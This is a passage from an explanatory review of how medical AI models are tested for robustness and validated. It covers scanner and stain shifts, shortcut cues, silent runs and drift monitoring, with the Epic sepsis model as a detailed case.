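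To see whether real laboratories cause the same problem, the researchers took tissue from three patients who had surgery in June 2022. Four hospital laboratories stained neighbouring slices of each specimen on three kinds of glass slide, and two scanners digitised every slide, producing 72 scans. StrongAugment's AUROC was at least 0.03 higher than RandAugment's on 24 scans, TrivialAugment's on 28 and RandAugment-HE's on 10. It was at least 0.03 lower on only one scan.

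This is good evidence that the weakness matters in practice, although the real changes did far less damage than the artificial ones. On most of the 72 scans, StrongAugment's advantage was below 0.03. The method designed for stained tissue also came much closer to StrongAugment than the general-purpose ones did, which suggests that staining caused much of the difficulty. The test provides a lot of evidence about the effects of laboratories and scanners, but very little about how the networks would perform on other patients, because the scans came from only three patients and were labelled by one pathologist.

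StrongAugment also made the result depend less on the random seed. The largest difference between the best and worst of five identically trained networks was 0.032 with StrongAugment and between 0.086 and 0.132 with the other methods.

### Scanning the same tissue twice

A computer filter only imitates a scanner, so some researchers scan the same tissue on several machines instead. *SCORPION* (2025) describes a dataset of 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. Most earlier work tested models on scanners not used in training, usually with different tissue on each, so a change in the output could come from the scanner or the tissue. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that large pathology models, which developers hoped would be unaffected by scanner differences, still give different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners.

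PLISM is a larger public set, with 46 types of human tissue, 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses it to test seven pathology models. The researchers took a small tile from one scan and checked whether, among 256 candidates, the model's internal representation of it was closest to that of the same spot in a second scan. The models matched the right spot in 75% to 98% of cases when only the scanner differed, and in 56% to 83% when only the stain differed. The stain comparison is less well controlled, because each stain needs its own slice of tissue and neighbouring slices don't contain exactly the same cells.

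These percentages count wrong matches, not wrong diagnoses, so they don't show how many patients a scanner change would affect. The same paper cites a study of identical slides on different scanners in which AUROC stayed largely stable but calibration shifted. Re-scan tests should therefore report both the AUROC and the number of decisions that change.

### High accuracy from fragile patterns

Re-scanning needs the original specimens, which most researchers don't have. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) instead alters the existing test images in 12 public datasets of small medical images. The alterations suit each type of image, such as air bubbles on tissue slides, speckle noise in ultrasound and dark corners in skin photographs. Each alteration comes in five strengths. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of five networks over the 12 datasets.

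| Network | Original images | Altered images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 points |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 points |

Four of the networks are within two points of each other in accuracy on the original images, but differ by up to 12.6 points on the altered ones. Someone choosing between DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 by internal accuracy would pick the one that loses three times as much accuracy when the images are altered.

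*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) used the same altered images to study why networks are so fragile. It compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the tiny change to each training image that most misleads the network, here at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps for any pixel. Adversarial training then adjusts the network to give the same answer with and without that change. The table gives balanced accuracy on two of the paper's five datasets.

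| Dataset | Training | Internal test | Altered images | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue, 9 classes) | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | 11% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 11% |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans, 4 classes) | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | 25% |
| OCTMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 25% |

On both datasets, the network that does better on the internal test does worse after the change. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the images that predict the label but are invisible to people and can be destroyed by tiny changes. To show that such patterns exist, they altered each training image just enough for a trained network to mistake it for a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a doctor, the new training set would look like the old one with random labels. A new network trained on it still scored 59.24%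 on the original PathMNIST test images, so it must have learned from patterns that a doctor would not notice.

On an internal test, such patterns raise the score just as the marker does in the invented example.

Accuracy probably wouldn't fall as far in hospital systems. Mouton and colleagues used images of only 32 × 32 pixels and networks with no earlier training on other images. Di Salvo and colleagues used 224 × 224 pixels and networks already trained on everyday photographs, and accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points on average. Adversarial training also didn't always give the best result on altered images. PneumoniaMNIST, a set of children's chest X-rays, was an exception. The researchers didn't try ordinary augmentation, which might have closed part of the difference with less computation. Although adversarial training nearly doubled the accuracy on altered PathMNIST images, the model was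 still wrong on more than half of them, so it isn't robust enough for hospital use.

### Balancing or reversing a suspected cue

To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, a researcher can change which images are in the test set instead of applying filters to them. In a balanced test set, the shortcut cue is equally common among diseased and healthy cases. In a reversed set, the cue mostly appears with the opposite diagnosis from the one it accompanied in training.

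In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on Stanford chest X-rays, selected so that the patient's sex agreed with the label 95% of the time. Their second experiment used retinal scans, with a faint artificial filter as the cue. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) introduced two cues at once. In one experiment, networks had to distinguish younger from older people by brain MRI, and both the person's sex and the study that supplied the scan correlated with age group in the training data. The table gives results for ordinary training.

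| Task | Planted cue | Measure | Ordinary test set | Cue balanced | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Sex | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Deposits under the retina | Image filter | AUROC | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Age group from brain MRI | Sex and source | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Fluid around the lungs | Sex and age | Accuracy | 82.6% | 64.0% | 42.6% |

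Fay and colleagues' ordinary test sets (the last two rows) have the same links as the training data, and the networks look good on them. Müller and Berens used the standard test sets, which lack the planted link, so balancing the films by sex made no difference in the first row. A mediocre network could also have an AUROC of 0.79, and only the reversed set shows that this one relied heavily on sex. When Müller and Berens resampled the training films to weaken the link, the AUROC rose to 0.88 on the first two sets and 0.84 on the reversed one, so the films contained enough information for a network to do better.

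The invented hospitals show the same ambiguity. At hospital C, where the marker is uninformative, a model that follows the marker in half of the cases where it disagrees with the true sign scores 65%. A weak model that ignores the marker and reads the true sign with 65% accuracy gets the same score. Only hospital D, where the marker is reversed, distinguishes the two, because the first model drops to 45% there while the second stays at 65%.

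A team testing a finished model doesn't have to throw films away to build these sets. It can divide the test films into those on which the cue agrees with the label and those on which it disagrees, and measure the accuracy in each group, $a$ and $d$. At a hospital where the cue agrees with the label on a share $q$ of films, the expected accuracy is

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,d$$

The model that follows the marker half of the time has $a = 90\%$ and $d = 40\%$, which gives the 45% at D, where $q=0.1$. The formula assumes that, within each group, both the accuracy and the mix of diseased and healthy films stay the same from hospital to hospital. In practice, $d$ is hard to estimate precisely, because films on which the cue disagrees with the label are often rare. With only 20 such films, an accuracy of 40% has a 95% interval from about 22% to 61%.

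A network won't necessarily use a cue that is linked to the label. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined over 100 recorded features of patients, scanners and images in a set of breast MRI scans. They grouped the scans by one feature, took all the training images with a tumour from one group and all those without a tumour from another, and tested the network on data with and without this link. When the feature was the strength of the scanner's magnet, accuracy was 99% with the link and 52% without it, even though the researchers could not tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye. When the feature was the type of surgery the patient would have, accuracy was 70% with the link and 74% without it. Networks seem to use a cue when it is easier to detect than the disease.

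These experiments used planted cues far stronger than most natural ones and networks built for the purpose, so they show what the method can detect, not how often commercial models have the problem. Applying the method to a finished model also requires labelling every test film for the cue. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) mention ECG cables, which networks can use to detect a partly collapsed lung. Labelling a few hundred films for cables by hand is easy, but Boland and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for every possible cue because hospitals record such details inconsistently.

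### General models that read text as well as images

Hospitals and patients also use general AI models that take a question, a medical record and an image together, and a researcher can change one of these inputs while holding the others fixed. *Text Over Image* (2026) does this with models asked to tell real X-rays and skin photographs from synthetic ones. It shows the models each image alone and then with four versions of the accompanying record. Because the image stays the same, any change in the answer comes from the text. The opposite test keeps the question and removes the image. A model that still answers correctly must be getting the answer from the words, so its score on the full question is poor evidence that it can read scans.

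Researchers can also combine the changes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, which gave 960 answers. Four yes-or-no details, for example, have 16 combinations. With such a design, researchers can estimate the effect of each detail from all 960 answers and check whether two details together do more harm than either alone. For true emergencies, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time.

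That 52% is an alarming error rate, but it doesn't measure robustness, which depends on how much the results change between conditions. A service that underrated the same emergencies under all 16 conditions would be stable but still dangerous. The 960 answers also come from only 60 cases, so they carry much less information than answers about 960 separate patients would.

Fixed test questions may also end up in a model's training data. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes tests of 16 language models in which other AI agents generate the changes. This makes the test harder to prepare for, but an agent that searches for failures will find unusual ones, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter them. Newer models have since replaced these 16, which date from 2024 and 2025, and those behind the early version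 of ChatGPT Health. Scores for general models go out of date within months, but the test designs last longer, and a hospital can rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Do artificial changes resemble clinical ones?

The most common objection to these tests is that they use changes no hospital would make, such as inverting the colours of a slide. Pohjonen and colleagues accept that some of their altered images would never occur in routine work, and Mouton and colleagues say their results need checking on data from independent sources. Tests of language models have the same problem. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* warns that such evaluations can diverge from clinical reality, partly because their datasets don't always match routine records in structure and completeness.

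The Helsinki study is the best evidence here that artificial changes are informative even when they are unrealistic. The training methods that did badly on altered Dutch images also did worse on the Vancouver images and on many of the 72 real scans. But the study compared only four methods, mostly on one type of tissue, and the artificial changes hurt performance much more than real differences did. It seems reasonable to use unrealistic changes to find weaknesses and compare models, but not to predict how much accuracy a model will lose at a particular hospital.

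Filters can imitate only some kinds of shift. They can make an image look as though it came from another scanner, but they can't make the patients older, give them a different form of the disease or change how radiologists label the disease. Choosing the test cases differently can imitate a new patient mix or disease frequency, if the data contain enough patients of each kind. Testing a change in labelling or in the disease itself requires new data.

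### Training for the test

A developer who knows which alterations a test contains can add them to the training data. Di Salvo and colleagues measured how much this raises the score. A network trained without augmentation had an average AUROC of 0.841 on the altered images, and training on the test's alterations raised it by 0.092. They then grouped the alterations into families, such as blur, noise and colour, and tested the network only on families left out of its training. The gain fell to 0.040.

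More than half of the improvement therefore depended on having seen the tested kinds of change. The remaining 0.040 was almost the same as the 0.039 from RandAugment, which uses no medical knowledge. Training on expected changes still makes sense, because a network that has learned to tolerate blur will be useful where images are blurred. But it is a mistake to present the full improvement of 0.092 as evidence that the network will cope with changes nobody anticipated.

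The same criticism applies to StrongAugment, because its training included most of the 15 transformations in the test. The stronger evidence for it comes from the 72 real scans and from its tolerance of noise, embossing and JPEG compression, which its training did not include.

Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* adapted seven pathology models using the PLISM scans and chose which saved version of each to keep by its score on PathoROB, the benchmark of differences between medical centres. All seven improved on PathoROB, one of them from 0.470 to 0.836 on a scale where 1 is best, though selection may account for a little of that. All seven also improved on a separate set of 38 cancer classification tasks, which is more convincing because those tasks played no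 part in the selection. Calibration got worse in several of the models, which a team that looked only at PathoROB would have missed.

### Choosing changes, magnitudes and pass marks

Studies of altered images usually report how much the score falls but not how large a fall is acceptable. A hospital deciding whether to accept a model needs a limit, and it should set one before seeing any results. The following procedure is one way to do so.

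1. **List the changes.** Start from the robustness specification and pick the items that a filter, a second scan or a different choice of cases can reproduce. Add any cue that the independence checks have made suspicious.
2. **Measure how large each change is in practice.** For brightness, this could be the range that covers 95% of recent films from the machines in question. Published strengths are a fallback, since their authors chose them for a whole type of image and not for one hospital.
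3. **Show the changed images to experts.** If radiologists can no longer read films at a given strength, a model's failure there says little. The better response may be for the model to refuse such films.
4. **Set the pass marks.** Each change needs a limit on the fall and a minimum for the score that remains, so that a model that guesses can't pass.
5. **Test at several strengths, including some beyond the expected range.** The strength at which the model breaks down shows how much margin it has. Also test likely combinations, such as a dark film that is blurred as well.
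6. **Keep some changes back.** Someone other than the developer should choose a few kinds of change that played no part in training or in choosing the model.
7. **Confirm with real equipment.** A few dozen specimens or test objects scanned on both the old and the new machine will show whether the filters were a fair imitation.

The hospital group that wants to use an edema model on portable X-ray machines might use the following plan. The numbers are illustrations, and the doctors who will act on the model's output should set the real ones.

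| Change | Magnitude | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | The range seen in 95% of portable films from a nearby hospital | Sensitivity falls by less than 5 points and stays above 80% |
| Motion blur | The same, then stronger until radiologists can't read the films | The same, within the observed range |
| The word "portable" printed on the film | Removed, or copied onto other films | Fewer than 2% of answers change |
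| Direction of the beam | Films on which direction and edema disagree | Sensitivity and specificity both above 75% |

The whole confidence interval for the fall in sensitivity should be under the limit, not just the measured fall. Suppose the team darkens 300 films that show edema, and the model now misses 18 that it had detected and detects 6 that it had missed. Sensitivity has fallen by 4 points, which is under the limit of 5, but the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 7.2, so the test has not shown that the model meets the standard. If the model had missed 12 more films and detected the same 6, the interval for the fall of 2 points would end at 4.8 and the model would pass. This rule makes passing harder with a small test set, which gives developers a reason to collect more cases.

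The team should also apply the pass mark to each type of change separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) randomly altered each PathMNIST image and measured the share of alterations that left the network's answer correct. For a network with 90.68% accuracy on the original images, the share was about 77% for changes in colour saturation, 66% for poor focus and only 40% for motion blur. A laboratory whose scanner sometimes shakes would need the figure for motion blur rather than the mean.

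This share usefully complements testing at fixed strengths because it estimates how often a model would fail, not only whether it can. But the estimate is only as realistic as the distribution of the random alterations. If strong blur affects one slide in a thousand at the hospital but a fifth of the random draws, the estimate will be far too pessimistic. The measurements from the second step of the procedure can supply a better distribution.

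## Validating at the hospital of use, and again over time

A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how the model performs on its own patients, with its own equipment and staff, rather than everywhere. Local validation measures this directly, using recent data from that hospital. Some researchers think it should replace external validation.

### Useful at one hospital and not at the next

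In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) imagine a model that predicts which patients at hospital A will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection. A prospective study finds that it helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, then adopts the model and gets poor results, because the model had learned to predict infections under hospital A's policy on the careful use of antibiotics, and hospital B has no such policy. Hospital B should stop using the model, but its poor results are no reason for hospital A to stop.

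If journals and buyers accept only models that work everywhere, hospital A loses a useful tool. Futoma and colleagues argue that this demand often leads to systems that are mediocre at many hospitals instead of strong at one. Local practice is often highly predictive, but a developer who wants one model for every hospital can't rely on it. Futoma and colleagues would rather ask whether the model works on new patients at its own hospital, and when and why it works. Staff who know that the model depends on the antibiotic policy will know to update it if the policy ends.

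The trade-off is plausible but probably varies a lot between tasks. In the intensive care databases that Rockenschaub and colleagues studied, a sepsis network trained locally had an AUROC 0.055 higher than one trained elsewhere. Futoma and colleagues accept that one model may serve many hospitals when the signs of disease are strong and practice varies little, and suggest retinal photographs as a possible example. They also want broad generalisability in research on the biology of a disease, where a result that depends on one hospital's practices would be misleading.

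### The case for recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) object in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that researchers usually choose external datasets because they are available, not because they represent the hospitals that will use the model. Companies then sell one model to hospitals with very different patients and routines. If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would ask how, given how much care differs between the three.

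The proposed alternative is to test the model at each hospital before launch and keep testing it for as long as the hospital uses it. Before launch, the hospital runs the model on historical records, then in silent mode, where it scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. The hospital compares the scores with patients' outcomes and can fine-tune the model on the same data. After launch, it keeps measuring performance and retrains the model when necessary. Software companies already maintain other machine learning systems this way.

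Fine-tuning produces a new model, and the data used for tuning can't provide a fair test of it. The hospital should set aside the later part of the silent run to test the tuned model, or do a second silent run.

Youssef and colleagues also expect local validation to show whether a model is clinically useful. A silent run can't show this, because nobody acts on the scores. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that technical measures often fail to predict a tool's clinical impact, so a hospital needs a separate study of what staff do with the alerts and whether patients benefit.

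### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), mentioned earlier, tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figures. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations. At the threshold studied, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It found 843 cases and raised 6,128 false alarms, about seven for every case found. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not already received timely antibiotics.

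Part of the gap may come from how Epic labeled sepsis cases. Senior researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and that billing practices differ between hospitals.

Michigan's result didn't apply everywhere either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists separate results for nine hospitals in one network, studied by Lyons and colleagues in 2023. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and was lowest at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis and highest at two where the rate was below 5%. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse at hospitals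 with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. Epic's figures are not always too high, though. For its model of general deterioration, Patel and colleagues calculated an average AUROC of 0.79, against the company's 0.80.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each fine-tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For each health system, they found the threshold at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

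| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, which had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But local testing is still necessary. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of sepsis cases there. The AUROC also didn't show where alerts would be most reliable, since MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon.

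The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores are unreliable without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model detected about 42% of all cases there. This figure depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory returns blood counts, so one hospital's result is a poor guide to another's.

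Health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, who cite a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Few hospitals publish results. Patel and colleagues found only three eligible studies of the first sepsis model, with 11 sets of results, two of them from Michigan. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some of these may have tested their version without publishing the results.

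### The silent run

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of a test before launch. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US, trained the second Epic model on about 250,000 of its own patient visits from 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the record system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. The researchers left the model unchanged throughout, calculated its performance for each week, and found no decline.

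A silent run can reveal problems that evaluation on historical records misses. For example, a test result timestamped 9:00 may not reach the model until noon, or a ward may record oxygen levels in a field that the model doesn't read. The scores also don't affect treatment, so the model doesn't influence the outcomes.

Before validating a model, the hospital has to decide what counts as a case. Mass General Brigham tried three standard definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 visits. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. None of these definitions is simply correct, since researchers designed them for different purposes. A hospital that wants earlier treatment should choose the definition that best matches the patients its doctors would want to treat, and have clinicians check a sample of records against it.

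#### How many patients

Steyerberg's simulations, described earlier, support a minimum of 100 patients with the outcome, and Steyerberg asks for at least 100 without it as well. When a condition is uncommon, the cases determine how long the silent run must last. If a share $\pi$ of patients have the condition, the hospital needs about

$$n = \frac{100}{\pi}$$

patients. At MetroHealth, where $\pi$ is 1.8%, that is about 5,600 visits, or three weeks. For the edema model on portable films, where a fifth of films show edema, it is 500 films.

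A hundred cases still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. If the model detects 80 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 cases. A hospital that wants separate results for children, or for intensive care, needs enough cases in each of those groups.

#### Resetting the threshold

The silent run also provides the data for setting a local threshold. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity. It detected 82.4% of sepsis cases under the definition used in training, but 21.2% of all visits reached it, and only 11.4% of those involved sepsis. Across the nine hospitals, it would have flagged about 250 patients a day, fewer than 30 of whom had or would develop sepsis.

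Whether that is acceptable depends on the staff who must respond. A more practical method is for the hospital to decide how many alerts they can check properly in a day, find the threshold that produces that number, and see whether the sensitivity is still high enough to be worth the effort. Different groups may need different thresholds. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18 instead of 9. The hospital should choose the threshold on the first part of the silent run and measure its performance on the rest, for the same reason as with fine-tuning.

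Good results in a silent run justify a cautious launch, but they don't show that the model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases. This would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts saved nobody.

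### Detecting changes after launch

In early 2020, COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

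A simple chart could have shown this without any labels. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a figure over time together with limits for its normal variation. If a share $p$ of $n$ patients normally have an alert, common limits are

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 24 hospitals averaged about 420 patients each. With $p = 9\%$, the limits for a hospital of that size are about 5% and 13%. The average share of patients with alerts was 11% in the second week after the first COVID-19 case and 15% in the third, so an average hospital would have crossed the upper limit in the third week. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

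An alarm is a reason to investigate, but the chart can't show whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

#### Stable accuracy on changing data

Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in the images a model receives. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) tracked a network that detects 14 findings on chest X-rays, using 239,235 images from a Canadian hospital group. The network's average AUROC hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived, although radiologists could plainly see the difference in the images.

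The researchers also tried a method that needs no labels. They used one network to reduce each film to 512 numbers and added the model's own 14 outputs. They then compared these values for recent and earlier films with a statistical test. The test detected the start of the first wave and, with some delay, its end.

A stable AUROC may mean that the model still recognised the 14 findings as well as before. But COVID-19 was not among them, so the AUROC couldn't measure how the model handled patients with the new disease. Averaging also hides changes. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of films from one hospital site, the overall measures changed by less than three points, while results for single findings changed more.

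Performance figures can also go out of date when a hospital labels only a sample of cases. Suppose a model is right for 90% of men and 70% of women, and a hospital with mostly male patients checks 90 men and 10 women each month. The measured accuracy is 88%. If the patients become mostly female, in the same proportion, the true accuracy falls to 72%, but the monthly check still gives 88% until someone changes the sample. (This simplifies an example from Kore and colleagues.)

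#### How many images it takes to notice

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three label-free methods on 130,486 retinal photographs. The best one trains a network to tell new images from old ones, much like the membership model of Debray and colleagues. If the network can do this on images held out from its training, the data have changed.

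The number of images needed to detect a change depended on the kind of change. For images too poor to interpret, about 150 from each period were enough. For a change to patients with other eye diseases, or to images of lower but usable quality, the method was fully reliable with about 1,000. For a change from both sexes to women only, it detected only 79% of changes even with 30,000 training images. Similarly, Kore and colleagues' test on chest X-rays never detected an increase in male patients when it had 500 films per period. With 4,000, it did so only when the added men made up 40% of the new sample. A hospital that takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year would need about five weeks to collect 4,000.

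The tests also raise false alarms. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, a hospital that runs one independent test a month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Even a real change may be harmless, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. But they also show that the sensitivity of a model for diabetic eye disease ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 depending on patients' ethnicity, so a change in who attends the clinic could greatly affect how many cases the model misses. The lowest figure is imprecise because it came from only 261 images. A shift test is therefore best used to decide when to label new cases, since only labelled cases show whether performance has fallen.

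### When to test again, update or withdraw

Youssef and colleagues don't say how often a hospital should repeat the test. One reasonable schedule is after every 100 new cases, and at least once a year. With more frequent tests, differences between results would mostly reflect chance. Even with 100 cases in each test, two sensitivity estimates near 80% must differ by about 11 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

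Some events justify an unscheduled test. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* notes that current guidance calls for tying monitoring to a response declared in advance. The hospital could use a plan that does this.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Run the new version silently beside the old one |
| New scanner, laboratory method or record system | Test on a sample from the new equipment before relying on the model |
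| New treatment policy or definition of the disease | Retest on patients seen after the change |
| Share of patients with alerts leaves its limits | Check the data feed the same day, then label recent cases |
| A shift test raises an alarm | Find out which patients or machines changed, then label a sample of them |
| Staff report a serious miss or too many alerts | Review those cases and look for others like them |
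| A scheduled test falls below the agreed minimum | Update the model or withdraw it |

The right update depends on what has failed. If the model still ranks patients well but its scores have shifted, a new threshold or recalibration is enough. If the ranking has deteriorated, the hospital needs a retrained model, which needs its own silent run. The hospital should withdraw the model if neither repair works, or immediately if it is putting patients at risk.

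Someone must have the authority to switch the model off, and staff need to know what to do without it. Switching it off gets harder once a hospital depends on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic versions silently at the same time, but the four health systems were relying on the alerts for patient care.

### Objections

Small hospitals may have too few staff and patients for all this. Two critical access hospitals (a US category for small rural hospitals) in Mass General Brigham together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months by the broadest definition, and 19 by the narrowest. Each alone would need most of a year to collect 100 cases even by the broadest definition, and by then the model or the patients might have changed. Hospitals with similar patients and equipment could pool their cases, although this brings back some of the uncertainty of external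 validation.

A smaller test can still reveal a large drop in performance. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) proposes that hospitals collect a few hundred local images, some chosen at random and some because they are difficult or dangerous to miss. If a developer reports a sensitivity of 95%, a hospital needs about 68 diseased cases to get good evidence that the sensitivity is at least 85%. In the paper's trial on 410 chest X-rays, about 1% of the hospital's yearly total, sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points below the developer's figure and specificity was 10.5 points below. Because such a set overrepresents difficult cases, it can't show how many alerts the hospital would get or what share would be correct.

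Labels often arrive late. A model that predicts death within a year can't yet be fully tested on this year's patients. *TRIAGE* recommends monitoring substitutes in the meantime, such as the distribution of predicted risks, and testing on newly labelled patients at intervals. These substitutes won't reveal a change in the link between findings and disease if the inputs look the same as before. For a slow outcome, the hospital therefore has to accept some delay or choose an outcome that doctors can check sooner.

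After launch, the model also affects its own test results. Alerts can make prevented cases look like false alarms, as mentioned earlier, but they can also make the model look more accurate than it is. The definition Wong, Currey and colleagues used counts a patient as having suspected infection only if doctors order cultures and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help create the label that makes the alert correct. The team found no significant change in sepsis rates after launch, and the new version replaced an older one that already raised alerts, so they think the effect was small. They know of no standard solution to this problem. The silent run is the measurement least affected by these biases, so a hospital should keep its results for later comparison.

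The most serious limitation is that a local test doesn't show why a model works. Futoma and colleagues cite a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because doctors gave them more intensive care. A model that rates asthma patients as low-risk will pass a local test at any hospital that treats them this way. If the hospital then uses the model to decide who needs intensive care, those patients could die. In the invented marker example, the marker-only model would keep passing at its home hospital until the hospital began sending patients to whichever machine was free.

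A hospital can check whether a model relies on doctors' actions by counting only the predictions made before those actions. According to Dutta and colleagues, other researchers found that the first Epic model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before treatment began, so much of its apparent skill came from actions that doctors had already taken. At Mass General Brigham, the second version did no worse when researchers counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, using the sepsis definition from its training. Its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, however, when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Controlled-shift tests can similarly check whether a model relies on other cues.

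### What external validation is still for

These limitations make Youssef and colleagues' proposal to drop external validation unwise. Local validation shows whether a model works at one hospital now, while external validation at several hospitals shows how much its performance varies and whether it is worth trying somewhere new. A hospital choosing between ten sepsis models can't run all ten silently for months, but it can discard those that did badly at similar hospitals. Regulators also need evidence before any hospital has used the model.

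External data can also contain changes that the local hospital has not yet experienced. No local test in 2019 could have included COVID-19 patients, but by March 2020 a hospital with no such patients could have learned from one with many. Although Futoma and colleagues criticise universal models, they say that only data from several centres can show whether a model generalises to a new institution.

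When a model's local test result disagrees with its results at other hospitals, the local result should usually decide whether the hospital uses it, provided the local test included enough cases. A model that fails a sound local test should not be used, even if it succeeded at ten other hospitals. If a model passes locally but failed elsewhere, as at hospital A, it may be worth using, but the hospital should first find out which local practice or machine the model depends on. It can then add changes to that practice or machine to its list of reasons to retest.

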